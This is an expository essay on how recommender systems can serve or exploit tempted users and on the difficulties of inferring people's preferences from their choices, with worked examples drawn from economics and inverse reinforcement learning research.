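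## Models of recommender systems that serve a tempted user

Models of temptation describe how a person responds to the options in front of her. On a video site or a social feed, a recommender system selects those options and learns from her responses, so some computer scientists model the tempted user and the recommender together. They find that a company that wants only what is good for its users can still make them worse off by treating the time they spend as a sign of what they want.

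*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to the host of a party. A guest sits beside a bowl of potato chips and soon finds that she has eaten nearly all of them. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that she loves chips and refills it. He may be right, but she may have hoped he would take the bowl away. If it had held salad, refilling it would have been a safer guess. The bowl would look the same in either case, so the host also needs to know something about the food to judge whether she wants more.

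### Why a longer session can be worth less

In the model, a user watches a stream of videos one after another. As in the dual-self models, she has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Her reflective side wants some number of videos and then has had enough. Her impulsive side reacts only to the video she has just seen, and if that video appeals to it, she starts the next one without considering whether to stop. Four numbers describe her situation:

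- *v̄* is the average value of a video to her reflective side while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time a video takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a video appeals to her impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

Her session has two phases. In the first, she still wants to watch. She watches one video for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, for an average of 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*) videos. Each is worth *v̄* − *W* more to her than her alternative.

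In the second phase she has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to appeal to her impulsive side. She watches one unwanted video with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which makes *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. These videos are worth nothing to her reflective side, and each costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

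expected net utility = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Kleinberg and colleagues give the same two formulas, except when the net utility would be negative. In that case the user doesn't visit at all, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose *v̄* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The user wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

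| Moreishness *p* | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

If the company raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions lengthen from 11 videos to 14. An analyst who treats session length as a measure of satisfaction would call the change a success, although the user now gains only a quarter as much from each visit. Her net gain falls to zero when *p* reaches 5/6 and sessions last 15 videos. At 0.9, a session would last 19 videos and her net gain would be −4, so she quits. As it raised *p*, the company would therefore see session length rise steadily to 15 videos and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the longest sessions a user will accept give her no net gain. They suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest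 users suddenly delete their accounts.

Sessions can also lengthen for a good reason. Suppose the company leaves *p* at 0.5 and offers more interesting content, so that the user wants 13 videos instead of ten. Her sessions again last 14 videos on average, but they are now worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 to her instead of 1. The company can't distinguish the two cases by average session length. A charity that wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for her benefit would have the same difficulty if it could see only her activity.

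The model assumes that the user can estimate what a visit is worth to her. A naive user might believe that *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. She would expect to gain 4 from each visit, lose 4 instead, and keep coming back. The company would see 19-video sessions but no fall in visits to signal a problem.

### When engagement and welfare rise together

A company can rarely change moreishness alone, because it chooses videos by features such as topic, length and style, which affect *p*, *q* and *v̄* together. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the company can achieve its content manifold. Whether longer sessions are good for users depends on the shape of that set.

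Suppose funnier videos are more moreish but also more valuable, so that *v̄* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. At *p* = 0, the user watches ten videos and gains 5. At *p* = 0.5, each video is worth 1.7 and she watches 11, gaining 7 − 1 = 6. Engagement and welfare rise together up to this point, after which sessions keep getting longer but her gain shrinks, reaching zero at a *p* of about 0.9. A company that maximised session length would make her better off at first, but it couldn't tell from its measurements when it started to make her worse off.

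Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without temptation, as when a company offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If *p* is zero and the user's time is worth 1 per video, ten videos worth 1.5 each leave her 5 better off, while twenty worth 1.2 each leave her only 4 better off.

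They also show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, average values all lie within 0.01 of 1.5, and the best available content gives the user a gain of 5 over ten videos. By their formula, choosing the most engaging content instead would reduce that gain by at most about 0.37.

A company could estimate *p* by asking users how long they had meant to stay. If someone wanted 10 videos and watched 14, the four unwanted ones imply a *p* of 0.8. But the company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, which is also zero for someone who never visits. In the example of the funnier videos, the user watches nothing unwanted at *p* = 0 but is better off at *p* = 0.5.

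Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest checking whether users are more satisfied after longer sessions. They show that satisfaction eventually falls with session length if *p* is greater than *q*, and eventually rises if *q* is greater. This test can mislead a company judging a design. In the worked case with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.9, among sessions of more than about nine videos, the longer ones are worth more on average because they are mostly sessions in which the user wanted more. A survey would find this pattern even though raising *p* from 0.5 had removed most of the user's gain. Comparing the satisfaction of users who received different designs would reveal the loss.

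Counting visitors also helps, because users with better alternatives leave first. A user whose alternative is worth 1 leaves when *p* passes 5/6, while one whose alternative is worth 0.8 stays until *p* is almost 0.9. As *p* rises between those points, the number of users falls but the average session among those who remain gets longer.

### Autoplay, breaks and thumbnails

Autoplay raises *p* in this model because the next video starts before the user has considered leaving. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced key measures of viewing among 76 American users. Its lead author, Brennan Schaffner, told UChicago News that the five-second countdown gives viewers barely any time to reconsider what they came for. But viewing might also fall because pressing a button is a nuisance, so the reduction alone doesn't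 show that the lost viewing was unwanted. Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing autoplay's effect across types of content. If it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with little value and little moreishness, which gives the user's reflective side a chance to act. Suppose adding breaks lowers *p* by 0.1 and lowers the average value of an item from 1.5 to 1.45. With very moreish content, where *p* starts at 0.8, the user's net utility rises from 1 to about 2.2 and her sessions shorten from 14 items to about 12. If *p* starts at only 0.2, her net utility falls from 4.75 to about 4.4 and her sessions hardly change.

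This calculation assumes that the recommender doesn't learn from the breaks. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report a case in which it apparently did. A short-video platform showed some users clips of celebrities encouraging them to go to sleep, and their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent. The researchers argue that users responded well to the celebrities, so the recommender showed them more celebrity videos and continued to do so after the campaign ended.

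Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to sites where the user picks her next video from a page of thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of appealing to her impulsive side, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent on a page of five and 65 per cent on a page of ten. A longer page contains better options, but she is less likely to choose among them reflectively. In their calculations, the page length that maximises engagement tends to be greater than the length that is best for the user. This does not always hold, because a user who fears getting drawn in may become choosier about staying.

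A user could also try to train the recommender herself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides reflectively whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. Suppose a tempting video would hold her for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for ten. If she always accepts the rewarding video, an engagement-maximising system will prefer to show it only if she accepts the tempting one less than half the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up whatever she would have got from the tempting video, so the effort is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later recommendations. Shirali finds that users can steer the system if they look far enough ahead, but are otherwise steered by it, which puts present-biased users at a disadvantage. Shirali also finds that a small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show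 disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look.

### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, are concerned with what a user chooses to watch more than with how long she stays. They give every item two properties. Its enrichment is the value she gets from it, whatever she herself wants to optimise. Its temptation is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

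choice score = *c* × enrichment + (1 − *c*) × temptation

Here *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. Her options always include something outside the platform, such as another app or going to bed.

After watching an item, she may rate it. Her rating depends on a feedback score of the same form, with a weight *f* in place of *c*. Anwar and colleagues assume that *f* is greater than *c*, because people tend to think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it.

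Their recommender maximises the total enrichment of what the user consumes, on or off the platform, which can differ greatly from the enrichment of what it recommends. One author recalls ordering *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as their first Netflix DVD and returning it unwatched four months later. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) found the same tendency among customers of an online rental service, who kept documentaries significantly longer than action films.

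Suppose *c* is 0.25. On one evening, the user's alternative is doomscrolling, which has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, so its choice score is 0.25 + 6 = 6.25. On another evening, her alternative is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 12 and a temptation of 2, so its choice score is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The platform can recommend one of three videos.

| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment she gets when she could doomscroll | Enrichment she gets when she could revise |
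|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 (she scrolls) | 12 (she revises) |
| Popular science | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6 | 6 |
| Cats | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

When her alternative is doomscrolling, the documentary is the most enriching recommendation but gives the worst result, because she ignores it and scrolls. The cat video does better, and the popular science video does best because it is just tempting enough to beat scrolling. When she has an exam, the popular science video draws her away from studying, which is twice as valuable. The platform should then recommend either nothing or the documentary, which she will turn down.

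If the platform showed all three videos at once, she would choose the cats on both evenings. In this model, an extra option can do a great deal of harm if it is tempting enough, unlike in standard models, where it can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it.

The platform may not know which alternative she has. If the probability of an exam is *r*, recommending the documentary gives her 1 + 11*r* on average, while the popular science video always gives her 6. The documentary is better when *r* is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent. Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform can decide one round at a time, each time recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gets from her alternative if she declines. They call this strategy "locally greedy".

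The platform does not need to plan ahead. The user always takes the option with the highest choice score, so recommending a list has the same effect as recommending only its highest-scoring item, and a strategy is just an order in which to offer single items. Each item remains available until the user consumes it, so if a strategy offers an inferior item before a better one, the platform can move the better one forward without reducing the expected total.

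The proof requires that what she watches doesn't change her. If tonight's viewing added to a habit stock and made tomorrow's videos more tempting, a platform that looked only one round ahead would miss that effect. The popular science video might keep her from doomscrolling tonight but draw her away from her revision next week. The theorem therefore applies to a tempted user, but not necessarily to one who is addicted in the economic sense.

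### Tests in simulation

Anwar and colleagues tested the strategy on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each recommender offered the users 15 items a round for 50 rounds. The comparison included recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation alone and enrichment alone.

The new recommender gave users the most enrichment in every scenario. When the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, recommending by clicks or temptation beat recommending by ratings or enrichment, because it kept users away from worse alternatives. When the platform's items were more tempting than the alternatives, recommenders based on clicks or ratings drew users away from better alternatives. The new recommender still did best when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past choices and ratings. But the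 simulated users chose by the same equation the recommender assumes, so these results aren't evidence that real people choose that way.

The researchers then used MovieLens, a film site whose data set contains 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users. The data set doesn't record which recommendations users saw or which they accepted, so the researchers simulated both from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that the ratings reflect enrichment alone (*f* = 1), estimated how tempting each film was to each user, and used these estimates as the true values in another 50 simulated rounds. The new recommender again did better than those based on ratings or clicks. The test used real films and ratings but didn't give recommendations to real people.

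To estimate its strategy from data, the platform also assumes that the enrichment of outside options is independent of their choice scores, which could matter in practice. The assumption fails for the two alternatives in the table, because the one that attracts the user more is much worse for her. Suppose they are equally likely, so their average enrichment is 6.5, and consider a history programme with an enrichment of 7 and a choice score of 5.1. The user would choose it over revision but not over doomscrolling, so she would get 7 half the time and 1 half the time, or 4 on average. A platform that assumed independence would expect her to get 6.5 on average when she declined the programme, and would value it at 6.75. It would therefore choose the programme over the documentary, which gives her 6.5 on average. It could avoid this mistake by asking her what she would otherwise be doing that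 evening.

### What a rating measures

This method of separating enrichment from temptation relies on ratings. If the platform knows both weights, it can calculate an item's enrichment from its two scores:

enrichment = [(1 − *c*) × feedback score − (1 − *f*) × choice score] / (*f* − *c*)

In the example, *c* is 0.25. If *f* is 0.75, the documentary has a feedback score of 8, the popular science video 6.25 and the cat video 4, so the ratings put them in the right order. If *f* is 0.4, the scores are 5.2, 6.6 and 6.8, and the cat video scores highest. The user still gives more weight to enrichment when rating than when choosing, as Anwar and colleagues assume, but her ratings are now almost as impulsive as her choices.

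The formula would still give the correct enrichment for the cat video, (0.75 × 6.8 − 0.6 × 8)/0.15 = 2. But a platform that wrongly took *f* to be 1, the value in the MovieLens test, would treat the 6.8 as pure enrichment and recommend the video. Small errors also matter when the two weights are close. Here, a feedback score that is 0.3 too high makes the estimated enrichment 1.5 too high.

The platform can't infer the weights from an item's two scores alone, because for any two different weights, some values of enrichment and temptation fit both scores exactly. Anwar and colleagues narrow the possibilities by adding assumptions about how tastes vary across users. But a good fit would not confirm that what they call enrichment is what users value on reflection.

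Ratings can also overstate how much viewers get out of serious films. When Netflix replaced its five stars with thumbs in 2017, its vice-president of product, Todd Yellin, described a big disconnect between what people rated highly and what they watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports his example of a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler comedy. On Anwar and colleagues' account, such a viewer finds the documentary more enriching and the comedy more tempting. But he may also think that a serious subject deserves five stars, whatever he got out of the film.

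For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, all of whom had engaged with low-quality posts although they said they wanted high-quality information. The researchers asked them to put together a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves, to give them less reason to present themselves well. The participants considered their feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. This suggests that they could recognise a better feed, though they might not have kept to it on their own phones.

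MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 98.8 per cent of these prompts went unanswered, but the answers were informative. Among the 551 that members later followed with a rating, the expected and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. People evidently know things about their own tastes that their records don't contain. But these members were predicting their ratings, so if the ratings were impulsive, the accurate answers predicted impulses. The 551 cases also cover only films that members went on to watch and rate, which leaves out films that people mean to watch but return unwatched.

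### Which side of the user to serve

Both models are built on the assumption that a recommender should serve the user's reflective side. Kleinberg and colleagues state this openly, treating that side's preferences as the person's actual ones. The assumption affects the results. In the worked case, the unwanted videos are worth nothing to the user, but she might get some enjoyment from them that she fails to count. If each gave her 0.5, her net loss per unwanted video would be 0.5 instead of 1. At *p* = 0.9 her net utility would then be 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 instead of −4, and the visit would be worth making. Session records can't show whether that enjoyment should count.

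Anwar and colleagues do not specify what enrichment consists of. It might mean satisfying a user's stated preferences, benefiting her in the long term, or providing something else she values. These can conflict, as they do for Arpaly's Emily, who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry that is wrong for her. If Emily rated chemistry lectures highly because she thought she ought to like them, the recommender would send her more of them.

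They deny that their recommender is paternalistic, since any recommender has to serve one self or the other. They suggest letting users choose at the outset between their recommender and one based on engagement, and expect users always to choose theirs, because it serves the goals of the self that is choosing. That is plausible for someone who signs up at noon after a bad night, but at ten in the evening her impulsive side might make the choice. Naive users and proud ones might also turn down their recommender, as they would the pub without alcohol.

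Asking users is still better than deciding for them based on their clicks. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural signals correspond poorly to people's second-order desires, which Frankfurt used to tell his addicts apart. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that learning what people prefer requires introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices. A user who asks at noon for fewer cat videos gives the recommender the kind of authority the drinker gave her bartender.

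## Attempts to infer what people want from what they choose

Most users never tell a recommender what they want on reflection, so researchers have tried to work it out from what users do. The usual method is Bayesian inference. A program starts with a list of hypotheses about a person and gives each one a probability. It then raises the probability of the hypotheses under which her actions were likely, and lowers the rest:

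P(hypothesis | actions) ∝ P(actions | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the cigarette shop's software starts with even odds that a customer is a contented smoker or a regretful one. Both kinds buy equally often, so her purchases leave the odds even. Then one evening she takes a longer route home that avoids the shop. If regretful smokers do this on 30 per cent of evenings and contented ones on 2 per cent, the odds that she regrets smoking rise to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. This change depends entirely on the two percentages, which come from an assumption about how each kind of smoker behaves.

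Economists and computer scientists separately developed methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that both assume people maximise their expected reward, apart from influences on each choice that an observer can't see. In the largest application they know of, researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The same approach may work less well for addiction, because many smokers buy cigarettes against their own judgement, which few people do when they choose a road.

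### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues made the first full attempt to account for temptation when inferring what people want from what they choose. Each hypothesis in their program specifies how much a person values each outcome, what she believes about the world, how steeply she discounts delayed outcomes, how randomly she acts, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of present bias. She chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(α × value). If α is zero, she chooses at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably she chooses the action she considers best.

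For a person who discounts hyperbolically, the value of an action at delay *d* is

value(*d*) = utility / (1 + *kd*) + expected value of her next action at delay *d* + 1

To calculate this, she has to predict her next action. A naive agent carries the delay forward, so she predicts that she will choose as if she were still viewing the options from a delay of *d* + 1. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero. The delay is zero when either agent acts, so only the sophisticated agent predicts herself correctly.

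In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice and Beth walk through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the café is worth 2 and then 8. With *k* = 1, the values change along the way as follows.

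| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 4 steps from the doughnuts and 6 from the café | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 2/7 + 8/8 = 1.29 |
| At the doughnut shop, 2 steps from the café | 10 − 8/2 = 6 | 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67 |

Alice is naive. She takes the shortest route to the café, expecting to walk past the doughnut shop, but goes in when she reaches it. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route. If that route is eight steps long, the café is still worth 2/9 + 8/10 = 1.02 to her at the start, which is better than ending up with a doughnut.

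Alice's route is informative because it makes little sense whichever place she prefers. The other doughnut shop was closer to her starting point, so if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone there. The program infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

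Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by Beth's longer route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A program that leaves out present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts, and has to treat the long walk to the café as a random slip. The 0.59 is close to even odds, and it rose as Evans and colleagues lowered the starting probability that the program assigned to very random behaviour.

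### Three experiments with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether such conclusions are sensible by comparing them with those of ordinary people. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the town, and they had already seen two walks that suggested she liked the café. They then rated several explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above explanations such as a wish for variety or for a long walk.

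The second experiment removed these hints. Participants saw no earlier walks, and the walker might be mistaken about what was open. Thirty-one people explained a version of Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained a version of Beth's. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or simple preferences. For instance, some thought Alice didn't know about the closer doughnut shop, or Beth had been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program's three most probable explanations matched the participants' three most common ones.

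In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café, and 54 per cent of them thought the walker preferred the café, close to the program's 0.59. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the idea that people assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often.

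These experiments show that the program makes roughly the same inferences as people do. They can't show whether those inferences are right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms. The second experiment also suggests that an observer who knows little about someone can easily explain her temptation as a mistake about opening hours.

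### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The program chose only among hypotheses its designers had written. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that limit. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what she wants, and the planner *p* represents how she turns those wants into actions, including her biases. The pair is compatible with her behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π.

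For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. So even someone who knew everything a smoker would do in every possible situation could not deduce from this what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, a common response to such problems, doesn't help here because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. To write these out, let *f* be the planner that always produces π, and let *g* be the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Let *D* be a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A minus sign before a planner means it treats every reward as its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The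 following pairs all produce exactly the same behaviour.

| Pair | What the smoker wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*, *R*) | To quit, though she also enjoys cigarettes | She plans sensibly but gives in to temptation |
| (*f*, 0) | Nothing | She acts as she does regardless of what she wants |
| (*g*, *D*) | To do exactly what she does at every moment | She always succeeds |
| (−*g*, −*D*) | To avoid doing what she does at every moment | She always fails |
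| (−*p*, −*R*) | The opposite of everything in the first row | She reverses every goal, then plans as in the first row |

They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces her behaviour and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into (*f*, 0), (*g*, *D*) or (−*g*, −*D*), so these three are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't rule out these pairs either.

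The realistic pair is probably more complicated, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The pair (−*p*, −*R*) is about as simple as the realistic one, since it adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which two opposite goals are both believable. A poker player with a very strong hand calls, matching her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls either way, but if observers could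 see the calculation that led to the call, they could tell which she wanted.

Of these pairs, (*g*, *D*) is the closest to what commercial software uses, because it is the purest form of revealed preference.

People still judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Asking the smoker how rational she is wouldn't avoid the need for such assumptions. People's assessments of their own values change with matters as small as the order of the questions, so someone would still have to decide which of her answers to use. The assumptions may not need to be elaborate. Even a fairly modest one, such as that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, would exclude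 the smoker who always fails.

### The unused gym membership

An observer might know exactly which bias a person has and still be unable to infer her goals. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate present bias with a woman who is thinking of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. Going home is worth nothing. She weights a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1+*t*), so before she joins, the whole plan is worth

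−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

What she does depends on how she handles this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the preferences she started with, so she joins and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't join.

Even if an observer knows that she is naive, knows her discount weights and can watch her indefinitely, he can't infer her rewards, because other rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour. The table compares her with a woman who likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

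| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, before she joins | +1 | +1 |
| Value of exercising, once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, with all times weighted equally | 13 | 0 |
| Joining and going home, with all times weighted equally | −1 | 1 |

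At each decision, the two women have the same preference with the same strength, so they make random slips equally often. But if a helper weights all times equally, the first woman is better off exercising and the second is better off going home. An app that nagged both of them to go to the gym would help only the first.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem has four conditions:

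- Every course of action comes to an end within a fixed number of steps.
- The person's choices affect the probability of reaching at least one state before the end. In the gym example, she becomes a member only if she joins.
- She is resolute, naive or sophisticated, and chooses better actions with higher probability by the same exponential rule that Evans and colleagues use.
- The weight she gives to the next step, relative to the present, differs from γ, the factor by which the helper's exponential discounting reduces value at each step.

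Under these conditions, for any reward function she might have, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy when the helper discounts by γ. In the gym example, her relative weight on the next step is one half, so the theorem applies to a helper with any γ other than one half. Another theorem weakens the last condition to require only that her discounting is not exponential, but it guarantees this ambiguity only in some environments.

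People who discount exponentially also leave some ambiguity about their rewards, but it is less harmful. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that their behaviour determines their rewards only up to an amount attached to each state. Suppose a woman who weights all times equally gets 5 more for joining the gym and 5 less for whatever she does next. Every plan that includes joining keeps the same total, so her best plan doesn't change. With hyperbolic weights, the gain of 5 counts in full when she decides whether to join, but the later loss counts as only 2.5, so they no longer cancel.

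*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) studies automated investment advisers and gives conditions under which a client's choices reveal both what she values and how she discounts, even if she doesn't discount exponentially. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the model doesn't cover temptation. It attaches each discount weight to a date, such as the year her child starts college, rather than to a delay from the present, so the client has no reason to abandon her plan when the date arrives.

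The theorem also doesn't show that the alternative rewards are plausible. Few people join gyms just to be members, and a program that started with realistic probabilities would account for this. It would then rely on its designers' prior beliefs about people as well as on what this woman did.

### Learning the bias from data

Instead of assuming a particular bias, designers could train a neural network to learn how a person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of the risk of assuming the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She works through several nights and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her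 draft so that she could write it again.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that her goals in some of the tasks are already known. They tested the methods on simulated people moving through small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner obtained by pursuing the goals each method inferred, as a share of the maximum possible. The last column is for a simulated person who was naive about her present bias and acted somewhat randomly.

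| Method | Average over all simulated people | Naive and somewhat random |
|---|---|---|
| Assume she is optimal | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Assume she is optimal apart from random slips | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Learn how she plans, with some goals known | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Learn how she plans, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Learn how she plans, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The method with neither assumption predicted people's actions best but was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. For the naive and somewhat random person, it correctly predicted 68.5 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 60.4 per cent for the method that was given some of her goals. A company that chose between the two by testing their predictions would therefore choose the one that was worse at finding out what people wanted.

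Learning also introduced errors, because the neural network planned imperfectly. For a simulated person who made no mistakes, an exact planning formula led to 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the method with some known goals led to only about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, designers will need to combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases. To use known goals for the smoker, a designer would also need tasks in which her goals were not in doubt, such as catching a train, and would have to assume that she plans the same way when deciding whether to smoke. That assumption may be wrong, because someone who is never late for a train may still smoke every evening.

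### Right and wrong models of a bias

When a program correctly models someone's bias, the bias can make her goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who had to merge into traffic and might care more or less about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her goals, so her driving revealed almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching the short-sighted driver provided roughly enough information to narrow four possible sets of goals to two.

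Beth's detour is informative for a similar reason. It shows that she is strongly drawn to doughnuts and would still rather not have one. Someone who isn't tempted by them walks straight to the café, and that route doesn't show whether she likes doughnuts a little or not at all.

In the same simulations, when a program treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. But in many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random slips. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. This suggests that a rough allowance for present bias may work much better for a tempted user than no allowance. The evidence is limited, because Chan and colleagues used simulated people,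 and the program always had the true goals on its list of possibilities.

Other researchers have studied in general how much a small error in the model of human behavior matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors can lead to very large mistakes about what a person wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large mistakes, but they identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the mistake grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If those conditions hold for a particular product, a more accurate model of human psychology will steadily improve its guesses, but otherwise a designer could improve the model and see no benefit.

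### Statements, regret and commitments

The smoker whom Evans and colleagues describe regrets smoking, but their program can't use her regret, because it takes in only her actions. A designer could add her words as a second kind of evidence:

P(hypothesis | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | hypothesis) × P(words | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The middle term used to be a serious obstacle because nobody could write down the probability of every sentence a person might say, but a language model can estimate these probabilities. *Language and Experience* (2025) applies this method to people learning unfamiliar games. A language model estimates how likely a player would be to give a piece of advice if a certain theory of the game were true, and the program combines that estimate with what it has learned from playing.

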